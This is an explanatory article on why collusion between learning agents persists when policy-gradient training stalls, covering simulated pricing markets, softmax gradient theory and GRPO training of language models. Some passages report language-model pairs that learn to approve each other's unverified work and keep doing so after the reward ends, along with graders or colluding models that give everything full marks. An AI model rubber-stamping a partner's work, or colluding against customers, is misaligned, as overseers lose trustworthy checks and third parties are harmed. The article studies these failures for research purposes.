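# Why collusion between reward-maximising agents can persist when gradient training stalls

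## Learning agents, collusion and what a plateau is

Algorithmic collusion is coordination between learning programs that raises their own rewards at someone else's expense. In the best-studied case, two sellers each use a program that learns by trial and error to set prices. Nobody tells the programs to cooperate, and they cannot send each other messages. Their prices start out random and rise over many thousands of rounds to well above the competitive level, so customers pay more and both sellers earn more. The prices then stop changing, even with further training under the same settings.

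The lack of movement seems odd, because either seller could take customers from the other by charging a little less, and the programs are designed to find changes that increase their reward. Training has reached a plateau, a stretch in which reward and behaviour hardly change. A plateau can mean that neither program has a better option, or that a better option exists but the training method no longer receives the information it needs to find it. More exploration would be mostly wasted in the first case but might help in the second.

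### How the agents learn

Reinforcement learning is training by reward. At each step an agent observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. For a pricing agent, the reward is that round's profit. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of rewards over time, averaged over chance events. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.95, a profit of 1 earned ten rounds from now counts as about 0.60.

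An agent does not know in advance which actions earn high reward, so it has to explore by sometimes taking an action that looks worse than the best one it knows. In the simplest scheme, the agent takes a random action with some small probability and the best-looking action the rest of the time. Designers often shrink that probability as training goes on. This lets behaviour settle, but it also gives the agent less and less new information.

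Q-learning is one of two training methods that come up repeatedly in work on collusion. It estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. In its basic form, it keeps these estimates in a table. After each round, it adjusts the entry for the action it has just taken, moving it part of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. It leaves every other entry unchanged, even if that entry is out of date or wrong.

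A policy gradient method directly adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. An action becomes more likely if it did better than the policy's average in the same situation and less likely if it did worse, and this difference is called the action's advantage. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), policy gradients provably converge to a local optimum for many common kinds of policy, while Q-learning can diverge once it replaces the table with an approximation.

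A local optimum is a set of policies that no small change improves, although a very different set may be much better. In a Nash equilibrium, no single agent can gain by changing its policy, by any amount, while the others keep theirs. Neither property guarantees a good result for the group or for anyone outside it. When several agents learn at once, each one's reward depends on policies that the others are still changing, so a guarantee for a single learner does not automatically apply.

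### Separate rewards and shared rewards

Agents can get stuck in two situations that look alike on a training curve. In one, the agents have separate rewards and do well at an outsider's expense, as the two sellers do. In the other, they share one reward and fall short of the best result they could reach together.

Here, collusion means only the case where the agents have separate rewards and an outsider is harmed. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) defines it similarly: the agents earn more than in the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and a third party is worse off than in that equilibrium. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Collusion*, a description of research it wants to fund, uses the word more broadly for any undesired cooperation between agents and gives bypassing safeguards as an example. Economists tend to be stricter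 and require a scheme of rewards and punishments that keeps each firm cooperating.

A pricing agent's reward is profit, so harm to customers affects it only through lost sales. High prices that both agents sustain therefore earn a high reward, and training does not lower them for the customers' sake. Competition normally protects customers because each seller gains by undercutting the other. If something prevents undercutting, the reward gives the agents no other incentive to stop colluding, and the collusion persists unless someone adds a penalty for harming customers to the reward.

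*Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the shared-reward situation. Two agents each choose *a* or *b*. Both receive 2 if they both choose *a*, 1 if they both choose *b*, and 0 if they differ. If one agent chooses *a* with probability *q*, the other expects 2*q* from choosing *a* and 1 − *q* from choosing *b*, so *a* is the better choice only if *q* is above one third. A pair that starts with both probabilities below one third will drift towards *b*, and each small step raises their expected reward. They end up receiving 1 each, although 2 was available. If either agent alone switched to *a*, both would receive 0, so the end point is a Nash equilibrium as well as a local optimum. A single central learner that picked both actions together would not have this problem.

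Zhang and colleagues also show that when agents see only part of the situation, the gradient can be exactly zero even though one agent still has a profitable deviation, a change of behaviour that would raise its own reward if the others did not change theirs. This can happen even when the agents' interests coincide completely, so a zero gradient does not establish that no profitable deviation remains.

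When agents share a reward and nobody else suffers, the designer wants training to escape a plateau and find a better joint outcome. For two sellers, the best joint outcome is the monopoly price, so a method that helped them reach it would make customers worse off. Remedies developed for cooperative teams therefore need care when applied to markets.

### The standard test market

Most of the evidence on pricing agents comes from one simulated market, which Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues set up for Q-learning in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) calls that market's demand model the standard benchmark in this literature, and researchers now use language models as sellers too.

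Two firms sell similar but not identical products, each at a cost of 1 per unit. In every round both set a price at the same moment. Customers then divide themselves between firm 1, firm 2 and buying nothing, according to a logit formula, a smooth rule under which a lower price attracts more buyers without capturing all of them. Firm 1's share of customers is

$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

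where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two prices and the final 1 in the denominator stands for buying nothing. Profit is the share multiplied by the price minus 1.

The two benchmarks are the competitive price, about 1.47, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and the monopoly price, about 1.92, which maximises the two firms' joint profit. By the formula, if both firms move from the competitive to the monopoly price, each one's profit per round rises from about 0.22 to 0.34, and the fraction of customers who buy nothing rises from 6% to 27%. If only one firm holds the monopoly price, the other is tempted to cheat, because cutting its price to about 1.66 earns it roughly 0.41 for that round, while its rival's profit falls to 0.20.

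The agents choose among 15 evenly spaced prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. Each remembers both prices from the previous round, so it has 225 possible situations and 3,375 table entries to estimate. The agents choose completely at random at first, then explore less and less, with the exploration rate falling towards zero. Calvano and colleagues counted a session as finished once neither agent's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 rounds. Sessions took from about 400,000 rounds to several million, depending on how slowly exploration faded.

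Across the learning and exploration settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, average profits ended up between 70% and 90% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. In their main setting, which they ran 1,000 times, the figure was about 85%. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Profits began to climb long before the agents settled, so the collusion did not appear only in the last stage of training. Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers took away the agents' memory or made them care much less about future profit.

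Agents that had failed to learn might also charge too much, so high prices alone would not have persuaded economists. The team therefore waited until each pair of agents had settled, then forced one agent to cut its price for a single round, to the most profitable level for that round. Both agents then continued with their learned policies. The rival cut its own price in the next round, and both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the agent that cut first lost more profit afterwards than it had gained in that one round.

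Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as retaliation. In their account, the agents had taught themselves a reward-punishment scheme that made undercutting unprofitable because the rival would respond. This landmark 2020 result shaped much of the later debate on competition policy. The measurements have held up, but several later studies dispute that retaliation keeps the prices high, including *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026).

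### Measuring how much the agents collude

Studies of this market usually report a collusion index, on which 0 is competitive play and 1 is what a single monopolist would choose:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{competitive}}{\text{monopoly} - \text{competitive}}$$

Some studies put profits into this formula and others use prices. Calvano and colleagues use profits and get 0.85. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso use prices and get 0.67 in their replication of the same market. Most of this gap comes from the difference in units, not from weaker collusion. Profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and flattens out near the monopoly price, so the first part of a price increase brings in most of the extra profit. If both firms charge about 1.78, the price that corresponds to 0.67 on the price index, the demand formula gives 0.87 on the profit index.

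The gap between the price and profit measures is widest in the middle of the range. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports an average price of 1.646 in this market, which is 38% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. If two firms both charged that price, their profits would be about 57% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

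Above the monopoly price, the profit index falls as customers leave, while the price index keeps rising. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, found this in a four-firm version of the market with language models as sellers. Markets made up entirely of a small GPT model captured none of the extra monopoly profit, giving the same profit index as competition would, but their prices had drifted above the monopoly level. Customers were worse off than under successful collusion, so a low profit index is not enough to show that a remedy has worked.

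### Why the gradient can vanish

A policy gradient method stops changing a policy when the gradient, the direction of improvement it estimates from experience, shrinks to almost nothing. This can happen for three separate reasons:

- No deviation pays: each agent's policy is already the best reply to the others, so any change by one agent alone would fail to raise its reward.
- A profitable deviation goes untried: a better reply exists, but the agent samples it so rarely that it has almost no effect on the update.
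- The reward is flat: all the behaviours the agent samples earn nearly the same, so no action has an advantage large enough to reinforce.

The example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 belongs under the first heading once both agents have settled on *b*. The pricing market is harder to classify. If retaliation sustains the collusion, no deviation is profitable there either, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that profitable deviations exist and the agents never try them. Training in which one model grades another can produce a flat reward if the grader gives everything the same high mark.

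The agents in the standard market use Q-learning, which has no policy gradient that could vanish. For a Q-learner, the equivalent of a plateau is a table in which the ranking of actions has stopped changing. The first two causes still apply fairly directly, because a Q-learner also keeps its behaviour when no other action would earn more reward, and also learns nothing about actions it doesn't take. But the details of how the two methods get stuck differ, and a remedy that frees a Q-learner may not free a policy gradient learner.

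### Preventing collusion and removing it

An intervention that works while agents are still learning may not work on agents that already collude.

Sivachandran and Paleja propose a method meant to prevent collusion. During Q-learning, it subtracts a penalty from an agent's reward whenever the agent's choice of price depends on whether its rival has just defected, so that retaliation earns less reward before the agent learns to retaliate consistently. Another way to prevent collusion is to choose a different learning rule at the outset. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* concerns a class of rules under which agents provably do not collude.

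By the time collusion has to be removed, exploration has usually faded and each policy has adapted to a partner that also colludes. The agents are then in the basin of attraction of the collusive outcome, which is the set of starting points from which learning leads to that outcome. Removing collusion requires moving the agents out of this basin, while preventing it only requires keeping them from entering.

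In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), pairs of language models checked each other's work under a rule that let them approve it only after reading a complete log, but the log was always too long to send. Approving anyway usually earned more reward, and pairs learned to do it. After Cahyono told them that the reward had stopped, they still approved each other's unverified work in 56% to 100% of episodes, depending on the model. Wiping both agents' memories reduced the approval rate to that of pairs that had never received the reward. When Cahyono instead repaired the channel so that complete logs could get through, the agents read them and rejected nearly all the planted faulty work.

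That experiment involved no gradient training. The record of past episodes preserved the models' habit, so we can infer little from the result about how a trained policy would respond. It does show that withholding an incentive from the start can have a very different effect from withdrawing it later. Most earlier work studied how collusion emerges, as Cahyono points out, so there is much less evidence on how to end it.

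## How a policy gradient shrinks to almost nothing

A policy gradient can be close to zero even when a much better policy is available, because its size depends on what the agent already does as well as on how much reward it is missing. The formula for the gradient shows how each of the three causes of a plateau makes it small.

### The gradient formula

Most of the theory concerns softmax policies. A softmax policy keeps a number, or logit, for each action in each situation, and converts the logits into probabilities:

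$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\theta(s,b)}}$$

Here $\theta(s,a)$ is the logit of action *a* in situation *s*. Raising an action's logit makes that action more likely and all the others less likely. Every action's probability stays above zero, though it may be tiny.

Take a single situation first, with reward $r(a)$ for action *a* and expected reward $V = \sum_b \pi(b)\,r(b)$. A small increase in the logit of *a* changes the probability of *a* at the rate $\pi(a)(1-\pi(a))$ and the probability of any other action *b* at the rate $-\pi(a)\pi(b)$. Adding up what these changes do to the expected reward gives

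$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta(a)} = \pi(a)\,[\,r(a) - V\,]$$

The bracket is the advantage of *a*, so the slope is the action's probability times its advantage. When there are many situations and actions have later consequences, the advantage compares long-run returns, and each situation counts according to how often the policy reaches it:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta(s,a)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d(s)\; \pi(a|s)\; A(s,a)$$

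In this formula, γ is the discount factor, $d(s)$ is the discounted share of time the policy spends in situation *s*, and $A(s,a)$ is the advantage. The leading fraction is a constant, equal to 20 when γ = 0.95. It multiplies $d(s)$, the action's probability and the advantage, so a logit hardly moves if any one of these three is close to zero.

### Where the three causes enter

Training can stall because no deviation would increase the agent's reward, so no alternative action has a positive advantage. In a strict Nash equilibrium, where every deviation lowers the agent's reward, the alternatives have negative advantages, and training reduces their probabilities whenever the agent tries them. The gradient shrinks as they become rare. The agent's average reward then comes almost entirely from its usual action, so that action's advantage is also close to zero.

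An untried deviation has a positive advantage, but the agent almost never takes the action or almost never reaches the situation where it would increase reward. The second possibility matters for pricing agents. If two policy gradient sellers never changed their prices in the standard test market, they would visit only one of its 225 situations, and their behaviour in the other 224 would get almost no training.

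This can hide a profitable deviation that takes several steps. The advantage of undercutting is calculated as if the agent returns to its usual policy afterwards. If that policy responds badly to a retaliatory price cut by the rival, undercutting may have a negative advantage even though undercutting followed by a better response would be profitable. Some action in some situation must still have a positive advantage, or the agent's policy would already be the best reply. But that situation may come up only after a price war that the pair never starts.

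*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example of how low visitation shrinks the gradient. An agent must move through a chain of situations to reach a reward at the end. If it chooses the forward action less than a quarter of the time in each situation, the gradient shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain, while the reward the agent misses grows. The example uses the exact gradient and a policy whose parameters are the action probabilities themselves, so neither sampling noise nor the softmax formula causes the problem. Some of the gradient's higher derivatives are also exponentially small, so methods that use curvature to leave flat regions do not necessarily help.

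When every action earns the same reward, every advantage is zero, no matter how many different actions the agent tries. For example, if a grader gives full marks to everything, more random actions will also get full marks.

### How long a rare deviation takes to catch on

Suppose an agent has one habit and one alternative, such as undercutting. The alternative earns *g* more than the habit, and the agent chooses it with probability *p*. The partner's policy stays fixed, and one logit controls *p*. The expected reward is the habit's reward plus *pg*, and its slope with respect to the logit is

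$$p(1-p)\,g$$

Under continuous gradient ascent the logit moves at this speed. The probability changes by $p(1-p)$ for each unit of logit, so

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2 g$$

For small *p* this is roughly $p^2 g$. Rarity counts twice: the agent gets little evidence about an action it seldom takes, so the logit moves slowly, and when the logit is very low, moving it a little hardly changes the probability. Solving the equation gives the time needed to get from a starting probability $p_0$ to one half:

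$$T = \frac{1}{g}\left[\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right]$$

For a gain of 0.2 the values are:

| Starting probability | Slope at the start | Time to reach one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 0.0020 | 541 |
| 0.001 | 0.00020 | about 5,100 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000020 | about 50,000 |

One unit of time corresponds to ten gradient steps at a learning rate of 0.1. The term $1/p_0$ accounts for almost all of the wait, so making the deviation ten times rarer makes the wait about ten times longer. An agent that starts at 1% spends nearly half of its 541 units getting from 1% to 2%. Its expected reward rises by only 0.002 in that time, so the training curve would look as if the run had finished.

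In the standard test market, a seller gains about 0.07 in one round by undercutting a rival who charges the monopoly price. Suppose the rival never reacted and the seller could choose only between the monopoly price and the undercutting price. Training would then take about 1,500 units of time to make undercutting likely if its initial probability were 0.01, and about 143,000 if it were 0.0001.

These figures are for an agent that knows its exact gradient. In practice, an agent estimates the gradient from samples. If it undercuts with a probability of 0.0001 per round, about 90% of batches of 1,000 rounds contain no undercutting, so they provide no evidence that undercutting increases its reward.

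The probability factor appears in the gradient because the agent generates its own training data. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) compared this with supervised learning, where someone provides the right action and training raises its probability directly. Under supervised learning, the logit in the two-action example would move at speed $1-p$ instead of $p(1-p)g$. The probability would take about 6 units of time to reach one half from 0.01 and about 10 from 0.0001, compared with 541 and 50,000 under the policy gradient. Schaul and colleagues also found that plateaus become more likely when one neural network handles several situations, because progress in one can set back learning in the others. The agent then learns one thing at a time, with plateaus in between.

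In principle, the plateau can still end. For a single agent with a separate logit for every action in every situation, Agarwal and colleagues proved that exact gradient ascent with small enough steps eventually reaches the best policy. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) also proved that the remaining shortfall after *t* steps is at most proportional to $1/(c^2 t)$, where *c* is the lowest probability the best action has during training. If *c* is 0.0001, the factor $1/c^2$ is 100 million.

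Both results require training to start from every situation at least some of the time. Mei and colleagues constructed a case where training never starts in or reaches some situations, so the gradient there is exactly zero and training can converge to a bad policy from any policy near it. Both results also apply only to a single learner, so they may not hold when the partner is learning too.

### Self-trapping with three or more actions

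With two actions, the better one always becomes more likely, however slowly. With three or more, the best action can become less likely at first, even when training uses the exact gradient. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives the clearest explanation. A corner is a policy that puts nearly all its probability on one action.

Consider three actions with rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and an agent that has settled on the second-best. Its average reward is 0.861.

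| Action | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Slope of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.139 | 0.0014 |
| Second-best (the habit) | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.039 | 0.0367 |
| Worst | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.761 | −0.0381 |

The best action has the largest advantage, but its probability is so low that the habit's logit rises about 26 times as fast. Probabilities depend on the differences between logits, so the best action becomes less likely even though its own logit is rising.

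This happens because the worst action pulls the average reward below 0.9, so the habit looks better than average and training reinforces it. Without the worst action, the average would be above 0.9, so the habit's advantage would be negative and the best action would become more likely. Close to this corner, the best action's logit rises faster than the habit's only if the best action is at least four times as likely as the worst. The required ratio grows as the gap between the best and second-best actions shrinks. Mei and Osband propose a modified update, Delightful Policy Gradient, that suppresses the influence of rare bad actions.

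Similarly, if a colluding seller occasionally tries terrible prices, its collusive price looks good by comparison, so training may make a slightly more profitable undercut less likely.

Mei and colleagues had already measured how long such traps last, using the same three rewards. They started one run with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94% for the best, second-best and worst action. The policy first moved to the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 steps to leave it. When they swapped the first two probabilities, so that the best action started at 5%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. In an example with five actions, training stayed near a bad corner for about 8 million steps.

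Mei, Xiao and colleagues then proved in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* that such waits are unavoidable for some starting points. With a learning rate of at most 1, escaping takes at least a constant divided by the product of the reward gap and the best action's starting probability. This matches the $1/(g\,p_0)$ term that dominates the two-action example. Larger learning rates and rescaled gradients did not work well as remedies, even on simple problems.

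A bad start is not even necessary. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, built a problem with at most three actions per situation and let the agent begin with all actions equally likely. The exact gradient method still needed at least

$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

steps to come within 0.07 of the best average value. Here η is the learning rate, $|S|$ the number of situations, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The situations form a chain in which good behaviour at one point depends on good behaviour further along. While the agent waits for the later situations to improve, it learns the wrong action in the earlier ones, and the delays multiply along the chain.

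This worst case is far from the standard test market. The theorem requires the number of situations to be at least a constant times $(1-\gamma)^{-6}$. At a discount factor of 0.96, $(1-\gamma)^{-6}$ is about 240 million, whereas the test market has 225 situations. So the result rules out a general guarantee of fast learning but does not predict how long a pricing agent would take. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) gives a milder bound. On some problems, softmax gradient ascent needs at least a number of steps proportional to the number of available actions to leave a bad region. That is still a serious delay for a language model, which has a vast number of possible answers.

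### Small differences in reward mean a small gradient

Developers also use policy gradients to tune language models. The prompt is then the situation, and the whole answer is the action. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general limit on how much a prompt can teach a model. If σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the answers the model might give to a prompt, the expected gradient for that prompt satisfies

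$$\|\nabla V\| \le 6\,L\,J\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

where *L* is the length of the answer in tokens and *J* measures how strongly the model's logits respond to its parameters. If σ falls by a factor of 1,000, the limit falls by a factor of 100. The level of the reward does not appear in the formula. A model that always earns 0.1 out of 1 has the same zero gradient as a model that always earns 1.

The same holds for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method that restricts how far the policy can move in each round of updates. The limit on PPO's gradient has an extra term that grows with the distance the policy has moved since the round began. That distance is zero at the start of every round, so the gradient from a prompt with no variation in reward is also zero at that point.

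The theorem applies when the agent almost never tries a deviation, as well as when reward is flat. In the two-action example, σ equals $g\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.002 when the gain $g$ is 0.2 and the probability $p$ of taking the better action is 0.0001. The two actions have very different rewards, but the agent takes the better one so rarely that the rewards it receives hardly vary.

Razin and colleagues checked that poor sampling was not the whole problem by training classifiers on tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the exact gradient. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels, which for some inputs did not include the label that would later earn the reward. On those inputs, policy gradient training failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised training reached one quickly.

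They also examined seven text-generation tasks with two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the tasks had many prompts where the reward was low and barely varied. On one of these, answering questions about stories, ordinary reward training reached an average training reward of 0.10. None of the higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures or entropy bonuses they tried improved on that. Supervised training beforehand raised the average to 0.54, and examples for 1% of the prompts gave 96% of the benefit.

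A higher learning rate fails because it enlarges the updates from all prompts equally, so the prompts without variation still contribute almost nothing in comparison. Supervised examples work because they make better answers likely enough for the model to sample, but they require someone who knows what a better answer looks like.

### When a whole group earns the same reward

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models to reason, makes the problem easy to observe. The model answers each prompt several times, often 8 or 16, and a checker scores every answer. GRPO then estimates the advantage of each answer by comparing it with the others in its group:

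$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

If all the answers earn the same reward, the numerator and denominator of the advantage are both zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that standard implementations then set the advantage to zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that such a group adds nothing to the reward part of the gradient. If training also uses a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself, only that penalty contributes to the gradient for this prompt.

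For rewards of 1 or 0, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the size of the update exactly. If *k* of *G* answers are right, the update points from the wrong answers towards the right ones, and its length is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

When a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the standard deviation of eight rewards is 0.5 if half the answers are right, 0.33 if only one is right and 0 if all eight earn the same reward. If the model solves a problem with probability *p*, all *G* answers in a group earn the same reward with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, that is under 1% when the model succeeds half the time, 66% when it succeeds 5% of the time and 92% when it succeeds 1% of the time. Groups of 64 would lower the last figure to 53%, but the model would have to generate eight times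 as many answers.

Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the update when a rare success appears. In the two-action example with a deviation probability of 0.0001, the plain gradient is 0.00002, while the average GRPO update for groups of eight is about 0.00026. But 99.92% of the groups contain no deviating action and so produce no update.

When the rewards in a group are almost equal, GRPO can amplify noise. It divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so differences of 0.001 caused by noise in the grader become advantages of normal size. The updates then push the model in arbitrary directions, and training may fail to improve anything even though the gradient is not small.

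Groups with equal rewards are common:

- He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and found that 28% to 45% of groups had equal rewards.
- Bay and Yearick calculated a rate of 44% for groups of eight from recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems.
- *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports equal rewards in 59% of 16,882 training steps on another mathematics dataset. The share rose from 54% early in training to 62% late.

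Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that GRPO's gradient becomes sparser during training. Some of this sparsity reflects success, because a model that has mastered a problem gets it right every time. The measurements are more worrying for problems the model always gets wrong.

He et al. point out that loss and accuracy curves do not reveal the problem. Across 245 training runs, the share of equal-reward groups early in training explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy. The runs differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, all of which could affect both that share and final accuracy, so the correlation does not show that equal rewards caused the whole difference.

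Most proposed fixes rely on finding groups with mixed results. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, throws out the equal-reward groups and samples more. *LEEPS* (2026) instead tries to choose suitable prompts before the model answers them, which avoids generating answers only to discard them. Both approaches need some prompts that still produce different rewards, so they cannot help if a grader gives every answer the same mark.

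He and colleagues propose adding made-up rewards to an equal-reward group before calculating the mean and standard deviation. This reduced the share of groups without a signal to between 11% and 18% and improved accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points, but it biased the gradient. When all the sampled answers are wrong, the added rewards are higher than the real ones, so training makes those answers less likely. When all are right, the added rewards are lower, so training makes them more likely. This is reasonable with a reliable checker, but if two colluding models gave each other full marks for everything, the method would reinforce whatever they were already doing.

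### Telling the causes apart

A group can receive equal rewards because the model already has the best answer, because it has never tried a better one, or because the grader ignores quality. Several measurements together can narrow down the cause.

The gradient norm, or the overall length of the gradient, shows whether training is still pushing the policy, but not why it has stopped. In the two-action example, the slope is the same at a probability of 0.01, where the agent is missing nearly all of the available gain, as at 0.99, where it is missing almost none. Agarwal and colleagues make the same point about exact gradients, which can be small because the policy is nearly optimal or because it seldom visits the situations where it could do better. The measurement should leave out any KL penalty or entropy bonus, because these can keep the gradient large when the reward contributes nothing.

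**Reward variance** has to be measured among different actions in the same situation, because differences in reward between easy and hard prompts don't help identify which answer to reinforce. *SCOPE-RL* tracks the share of prompts whose answers earn different rewards, which takes almost no extra computation because GRPO already computes the numbers. Low variance confirms that the agent has little to learn from its samples, but an agent that always repeats the same action will have low variance under all three causes.

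**Entropy** measures how random the policy is. If entropy is high and the reward variance is close to zero, the agent is trying different actions that all earn about the same reward, which suggests the reward is flat. If entropy is low, there may be a better deviation that the agent hasn't tried, or there may be none. For language models, the entropy of the wording can be misleading, because a model that approves every piece of work in a hundred different phrasings has high entropy but only one behaviour. It is better to measure how often the model approves or rejects work.

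**Gain from a best response.** This test holds the partners' policies fixed, finds the policy that would earn agent *i* the most against them, and compares the result with what the agent earns now:

$$\text{gain}_i = \max_{\pi'} V_i(\pi', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

Here $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the partners' policies. A clearly positive gain means that a profitable deviation exists and the agent has not learned it in training. A gain of zero can mean either that the alternatives earn less or that reward is flat and they earn the same. A researcher can tell which by forcing the agent to take some alternative actions and comparing the rewards.

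| Measurement | No deviation pays | Profitable deviation untried | Flat reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero, or noise under GRPO |
| Reward variance among sampled actions | Usually low | Low | Low |
| Entropy | Usually low | Usually low | Can be high |
| Gain from a best response | Zero | Positive | Zero |
| Reward for forced alternatives | Lower, or no higher | Higher for at least one deviation | The same |

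In the standard test market, the best-response test is easy to run. Once the rival's policy is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary decision problem with 225 situations and 15 prices, which a computer can solve exactly. For language models, nobody can search every possible policy, so researchers would have to train a new model against the fixed partners and see how much it earns. If the new model finds a profitable deviation, the original model's policy was not a best response. If it finds none, it may have got stuck on a plateau of its own, especially if it started from the same weights as the original or trained with the same method.

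## When collusion is a stable end point for gradient learners

When no agent can gain by deviating, gradient training can keep agents colluding and also bring them back to collusion after a disturbance. They return only if the gradients at nearby policies lead back to collusion, so a zero gradient at the collusive policies is not enough.

Zhang and colleagues find a case where the gradient is zero despite a profitable deviation, but that point is not stable. An agent repeatedly chooses left or right without seeing a hidden state, which is L, R or M. The reward is 1 in L and R and 0 in M. Choosing left leads to L from L or M, and to M from R. Choosing right leads to R from R or M, and to M from L. An agent that changes sides therefore loses a round's reward. If it chooses left half the time, its average reward is 2/3 and its gradient is zero, because the benefit of choosing left in L cancels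 the harm in R. This is also the lowest average reward that any fixed probability of choosing left can give. Choosing left a quarter of the time, for example, earns about 0.77. Any sampling error moves the agent off this point, and the gradient then moves it further away.

### How two agents with one reward get trapped

The coordination example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 does contain a stable trap. If *p* and *q* are the two agents' probabilities of choosing *a*, the expected reward is

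$$J(p,q) = 2pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 1 - p - q + 3pq$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla J = (3q-1,\; 3p-1)$$

Each agent's slope depends only on what the other agent does, so below one third, each agent's move towards *b* makes the other's slope even more negative.

The starting reward barely indicates where a pair will end up. A pair that starts with both probabilities at 0.3 earns 0.67 at first and ends at 1, while a pair that starts with both at 0.4 earns 0.68 at first and ends at 2. If the agents adjust their probabilities directly, in small exact gradient steps, every start with *p* + *q* below 2/3 leads to *b*. These make up 22% of all possible starts, and in some of them one agent's probability is well above one third.

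Suppose a pair has settled on *b* and both agents move 1% of their probability to *a*. They now both choose *a* in only 0.01% of rounds and mismatch in almost 2%, so their reward falls from 1 to 0.980. If they kept raising their probabilities of *a* equally, the reward would fall to 0.67 when each probability reached one third, and would not exceed 1 until each passed two thirds.

A central policy that picks both actions avoids the mismatches. Its expected reward is twice the probability of (*a*, *a*) plus the probability of (*b*, *b*). If it starts by always picking (*b*, *b*), moving 1% of the probability to (*a*, *a*) raises the reward from 1 to 1.01. Every such shift helps, and there is no worse local optimum to get stuck in. The policy may still learn slowly if it rarely tries (*a*, *a*). By the two-action formula for rare deviations, a softmax policy that gives (*a*, *a*) a probability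 of 0.0001 and (*b*, *b*) the rest would need about 10,000 units of time to make the better pair likely.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a strong enough entropy bonus removes such traps for separate agents, though it changes the objective they maximise.

### Teams that share one policy

Developers often train a team by giving every agent a copy of the same policy, which forces *p* and *q* to be equal. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proved that if interchangeable agents with a common reward reach a local optimum while sharing a policy, no agent can improve the reward by changing only its own policy, however large the change.

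The proof compares how often one agent switches actions alone with how often several switch together. Suppose one agent could raise the team's reward by switching to some action. If all the agents shift a tiny probability ε to that action, the chance that exactly one switches is proportional to ε, while the chance that two or more switch together is at most proportional to ε². For small enough ε, the benefit of single switches outweighs any harm from joint ones, so the shared policy is not a local optimum.

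For a developer, this means that fine-tuning one copy after joint training cannot help, because at least two copies have to change. Whether a small joint change is enough depends on the equilibrium. It is enough in an example where two taxis each choose between passengers going home and passengers going to work. The taxis earn 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same group. If they share a policy, they do best by each tossing a fair coin, which earns 1.5 on average. As long as one taxi tosses a coin, the average stays at 1.5 whatever the other does. But if one becomes slightly more likely to choose the home group and the other the work group, the average rises, and each can then raise it by moving further in the same direction.

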